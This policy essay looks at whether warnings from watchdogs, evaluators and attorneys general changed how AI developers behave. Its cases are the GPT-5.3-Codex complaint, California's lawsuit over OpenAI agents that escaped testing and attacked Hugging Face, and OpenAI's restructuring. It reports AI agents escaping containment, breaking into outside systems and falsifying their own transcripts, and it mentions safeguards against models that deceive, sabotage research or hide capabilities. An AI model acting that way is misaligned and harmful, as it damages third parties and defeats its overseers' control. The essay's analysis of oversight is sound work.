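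Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it harder to suspend models, but also some reason to distrust officials. In February the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon, and in June it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Review by a judge would give some protection against politically motivated orders. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a hearing before the department within 30 days of applying, but mostly prevents court review until there is a final order. A better compromise would let the secretary stop a model immediately and have a judge review the order within a few days.

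Anthropic's draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would protect whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't do. If the draft keeps the framework's thresholds, it would also cover many more developers, including one that spends heavily on research and sells nothing. Both bills would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so a weak federal duty could replace stronger state ones.

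A weakness of both 72-hour rules is that they apply only when a catastrophe is imminent. For example, an evaluator who had noticed weeks before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's agents could get out would have found a serious fault, but could hardly have sworn that more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that advocates independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

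The FRONTIER Act's seven-day deadline for reporting that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds might have covered this case, since it applies whether or not a catastrophe is close. This rule may be more useful than the 72-hour one because evaluators would have to report a change in the evidence rather than predict a disaster.

Neither proposal is likely to help anyone soon. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and Baker Botts describes Anthropic's text as an early draft with several competitors. But Anthropic could adopt its own idea without Congress by writing the 72-hour duty into its contracts with METR and Accenture now, with the 72 hours starting when the evaluator finds the danger.

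## Whether warnings change what governments and companies do

A warning that reaches an agency within 72 hours helps only if somebody acts on it. It is hard to tell how often warnings lead to action, because a government that acts soon after receiving one may have had other reasons. If a watchdog complains about a company on Monday and a state opens an investigation on Friday, the complaint may have prompted the investigation, or the state may have been preparing it for months. Clues include whether officials rely on the watchdog's evidence, who else was pressing them, and what they were doing before the warning arrived.

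Three cases have enough of a public record to try to assess whether warnings change what governments and companies do. All three concern OpenAI, and in each much depended on Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes a model that can carry out long programming tasks. Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help somebody do significant damage. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the model's release broke SB 53, California's law requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

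The Midas Project relied on a passage in OpenAI's framework that requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, in case the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

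OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card.

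OpenAI's defence holds only if it is right about both the wording of its rule and the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on substitute measures and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, because a company that can wait until release day to explain its rule can choose an explanation that suits the model.

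Bonta's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, there is no public sign that California has acted on the complaint. The office may have looked into the complaint and agreed with OpenAI, or may still be investigating.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have corrected the passage either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's legal structure, noted in September that the company hadn't updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. Clarifying the ambiguous sentence would have been about the easiest way to respond to the complaint.

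In May, however, OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The coalition considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. In the older document OpenAI commits to working with outsiders on evaluations, but in the newer one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, whereas the newer one largely covers those it releases.

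The coalition is a critic of OpenAI, but anyone can check its reading by comparing the two texts. If that reading is right, OpenAI responded to a law that makes promises enforceable by putting fewer promises in writing. There is no evidence that the Midas Project's complaint caused this, and SB 53 and the European code gave the company reason enough. But the complaint had shown OpenAI's lawyers that a generous promise could be used against the company, and a watchdog that enforces promises strictly risks teaching companies to make fewer.

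### From Hugging Face to the San Francisco court

Hugging Face itself first disclosed the July break-in and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI says it learned only then that its agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

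California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Reuters reported that it was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

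California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state's other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

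The state also alleges that OpenAI didn't carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Nine months earlier, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaching a different passage of the same framework. But California sued under older laws that apply to any business, and did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, the law written for such breaches.

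One drawback of that choice is that the penalties may be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company would together owe $400,000, roughly the value of the computing that METR used to investigate the attack. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Even so, OpenAI probably has more to fear from the other remedies, which are an order to change how it tests models and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

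OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he said it had published a technical report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models got into other organisations' systems. This supports his complaint that the state is singling OpenAI out, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

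### What the outside investigators contributed

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the main accusations in its opening paragraphs, the first eight of which name no outside investigator. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint gives the same numbers of agents as METR's team did in August, but OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so the match doesn't show where the state got the numbers.

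California's most damaging number came from OpenAI rather than from a monitor. The company supplied a count of more than 80 incidents, which is higher than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The count covers incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. METR's investigators, who worked on site but within a scope OpenAI had agreed to, couldn't have produced this count.

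Legal power also had limits. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). So the state apparently learned how many incidents there were but little about most of them.

California would probably have sued without METR's report. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with a large platform, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility within days. Bonta's office was involved before METR's team published anything. The report may have made the lawsuit easier to write.

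Outsiders contributed more to the accusation that the attack was part of a pattern. The state says that OpenAI "and third parties" have since identified similar attacks, including some on code databases and foreign government databases. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some of their incidents only after independent researchers found them. Without that work, OpenAI could have presented the Hugging Face attack as an isolated incident for longer.

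Warnings that failed at the time may also help California's case against OpenAI now. The state alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and each earlier warning makes these claims easier to prove. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The complaint also quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users and likewise alleged that it had disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. An ignored warning can therefore help assign blame later if somebody wrote it down and dated it, but by then it can do nothing more.

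### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board still controlled the business when the company proposed a new structure to attract investors. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included former OpenAI employees, published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change. The following month OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all, and mentioned its talks with both attorneys general.

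The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, with 20 concessions that the two officials had secured. The coalition thinks the most important one is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security matters. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release. The coalition still calls the outcome "a major loss for the public".

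The attorneys general's success is easier to explain than the coalition's contribution to it. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so it needed the cooperation of both states' attorneys general, who could have delayed or perhaps blocked its plan. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI had already released the model and did not need officials' cooperation.

Others were also pressing the officials. In January 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen had asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to Insurance Journal's *Group Wants California AG to Investigate OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* (2024). In September 2025, after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT, Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI that the deaths were "unacceptable" and asked for more information about its safety precautions. The San Francisco Standard's *California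 puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that the letter came days after the parents of a 16-year-old blamed the company for his suicide. Later that month Bonta told Bloomberg he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

The deaths probably did more than any open letter to make safety central to the negotiations. The coalition more plausibly influenced the form of the concessions, since it had argued for months that the nonprofit must keep control, and the nonprofit did keep its power over safety. But the officials were reviewing the plan anyway, and nobody outside their offices knows what they would have demanded without the campaign.

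A company can also make a concession without changing how it behaves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's case against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had delayed other models. He said he met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence in any of the three cases that a check slowed OpenAI down. But the committee was responsible for safety before the agreement, and the dates of the delays aren't public, so the attorneys general may have had nothing to do with them.

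Nine months after the restructuring, the committee faced the Hugging Face attack. The coalition couldn't find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain agents. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee OpenAI. In September the coalition asked the company to address these points in the first annual report that the agreement requires, and urged the attorneys general to watch what the company disclosed.

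The same September update criticised OpenAI for not yet appointing the extra nonprofit-only director the agreement required. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano at about that time. The agreement's deadline is a simpler explanation for the appointment than the criticism is.

### Inquiries without results so far

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, neither that disclosure nor METR's report can have prompted it. The Commission can demand documents, and it hasn't announced any findings.

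Congress may do more from January, when Democrats will have majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Lori Trahan is reportedly rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting, but Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes.

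Voters may have done more than monitors to prompt the committees' questions. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The question combined two issues, however, and some of those voters may have been angry about a data centre's electricity use without ever having heard of evaluators such as METR. Evaluators and watchdogs probably have more influence over what the committees ask than over whether they ask anything.

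In November, rather than keep waiting for officials to act, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta used. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of agents that got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the judge lets the suit proceed, the groups may be able to demand internal records, which no watchdog can do by writing a report. That would strengthen their position more than anything they won in the three earlier cases.

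### What ratings and shaming have done elsewhere

There are so few cases in AI that research on older forms of outside pressure is useful. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred American companies and an agency that rated their environmental records for socially responsible investors. The agency expanded its coverage during the period, so some companies received their first rating without asking for one. This let Chatterji and Toffel compare newly rated companies with others, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government.

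Companies that received poor ratings later reduced their emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply. The ratings weren't assigned at random, so the poorly rated companies may have differed in other ways. But the expansion of the ratings makes it less likely that companies sought a rating when they were about to improve.

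This is encouraging for groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI developers, but nobody can repeat the study on those developers. The institute grades nearly all the leading companies, leaving no comparable unrated group, and AI has no equivalent of the emissions figures. The nearest thing to an outcome is discouraging, since four leading developers weakened or dropped their pause pledges while watchdogs were grading them. They might have dropped more without the grades, but pausing is expensive, and Chatterji and Toffel found that companies responded most strongly where improvement was cheap.

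In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) studied whether public criticism makes governments respect human rights, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. The criticism came from the United Nations, campaigning organisations and the Western press. Criticised governments often improved political rights afterwards but rarely reduced killing and torture, and some increased them. The data are observational, and a government may attract criticism because its abuses are already getting worse. This would make the criticism look useless or harmful even if it helped a little.

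She offers two explanations. Some governments couldn't stop the violence because they didn't control their own police or soldiers. Others made a visible improvement, such as holding an election, and used violence to limit its effects.

Both explanations may also apply to AI companies. A developer might want its agents to stay within their limits but not know how to ensure it. The Associated Press notes that OpenAI published research in November finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Or a developer might respond to criticism by improving its documents without making the more difficult changes to its practices. On 16 September OpenAI promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later California said that OpenAI had admitted more incidents to the state than it had disclosed publicly. If that is right,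 OpenAI's policy improved more than its disclosures did.

### A good name without a change in conduct

Some critics go further and argue that monitoring makes matters worse, because a company can point to its monitors while carrying on as before. In OpenAI's response to the lawsuit, for example, Pusateri cited the independent report as evidence of the company's openness, although the agreed scope had excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. People who hear only that OpenAI commissioned an independent report might assume the investigators had checked the safeguards.

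Outside monitors have led companies to make some changes. Anthropic corrected its sabotage report after METR's questions and changed its defences after government testers got round them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring. These changes probably made the models somewhat safer, but they were also in the companies' own interest, and the companies had invited the people who suggested them. None of these findings is known to have stopped a release.

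Monitoring can also damage a company's reputation. The public learned from the report OpenAI now cites that some of the company's agents had falsified their own transcripts. Publishing such findings makes a monitor's praise more valuable and its criticism harder to dismiss. The risk of lending a company undeserved credibility is greatest when the public learns only that a monitor was present, as with reports that the company may block or limit to a summary.

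Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that testing needs to be backed by other tools, citing the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast. The three cases mostly support her view. OpenAI made its largest concessions to officials who could obstruct its plans, and it gave its count of lost agents to an attorney general who could go to court.

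SB 53 already allowed fines when the Midas Project complained, but no visible action followed. An attorney general has limited staff and many other cases, and may not want to test a new law on an ambiguous sentence about a model that hasn't hurt anyone. Even when fines are available, enforcement depends on whether an official thinks a case is worth bringing, and a monitor can influence that decision by finding a clear breach and documenting it well.

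### What the successful warnings had in common

The warnings that had an effect came while the company still had a decision to make or a fault it could easily fix. The coalition wrote to the attorneys general months before they ruled on the restructuring. METR questioned Anthropic's sabotage report while Anthropic was still revising it. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint came after the release, when the remedy would have been to withdraw the product or pay a fine.

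The recipients could also check these warnings largely for themselves. Anthropic's staff could tell whether METR had found a gap in their argument, and Bonta could read OpenAI's proposed structure. By contrast, to uphold the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, his office would have had to settle a dispute about wording and then decide how autonomous the model was, which even OpenAI couldn't measure reliably.

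Public harm seems to have mattered more than either. The safety terms of the restructuring and the November lawsuit both followed events that had harmed families or another company. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. This is bad news for people who monitor AI to prevent disasters, because warnings work best after some of the damage has happened.

There is little evidence for these patterns. Of the three main cases, one brought concessions that the campaigners regard as a loss, one is awaiting a judge's decision and one has had no visible result. All involve the same company and the same attorney general, who may be unusual. The record also leaves out private warnings that led a developer to fix a fault quietly, and those that a developer ignored without anything going wrong. Attorneys general could improve the evidence with little effort by publishing,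 once a year and without naming companies, how many complaints about AI safety they received and how many led them to ask for documents.
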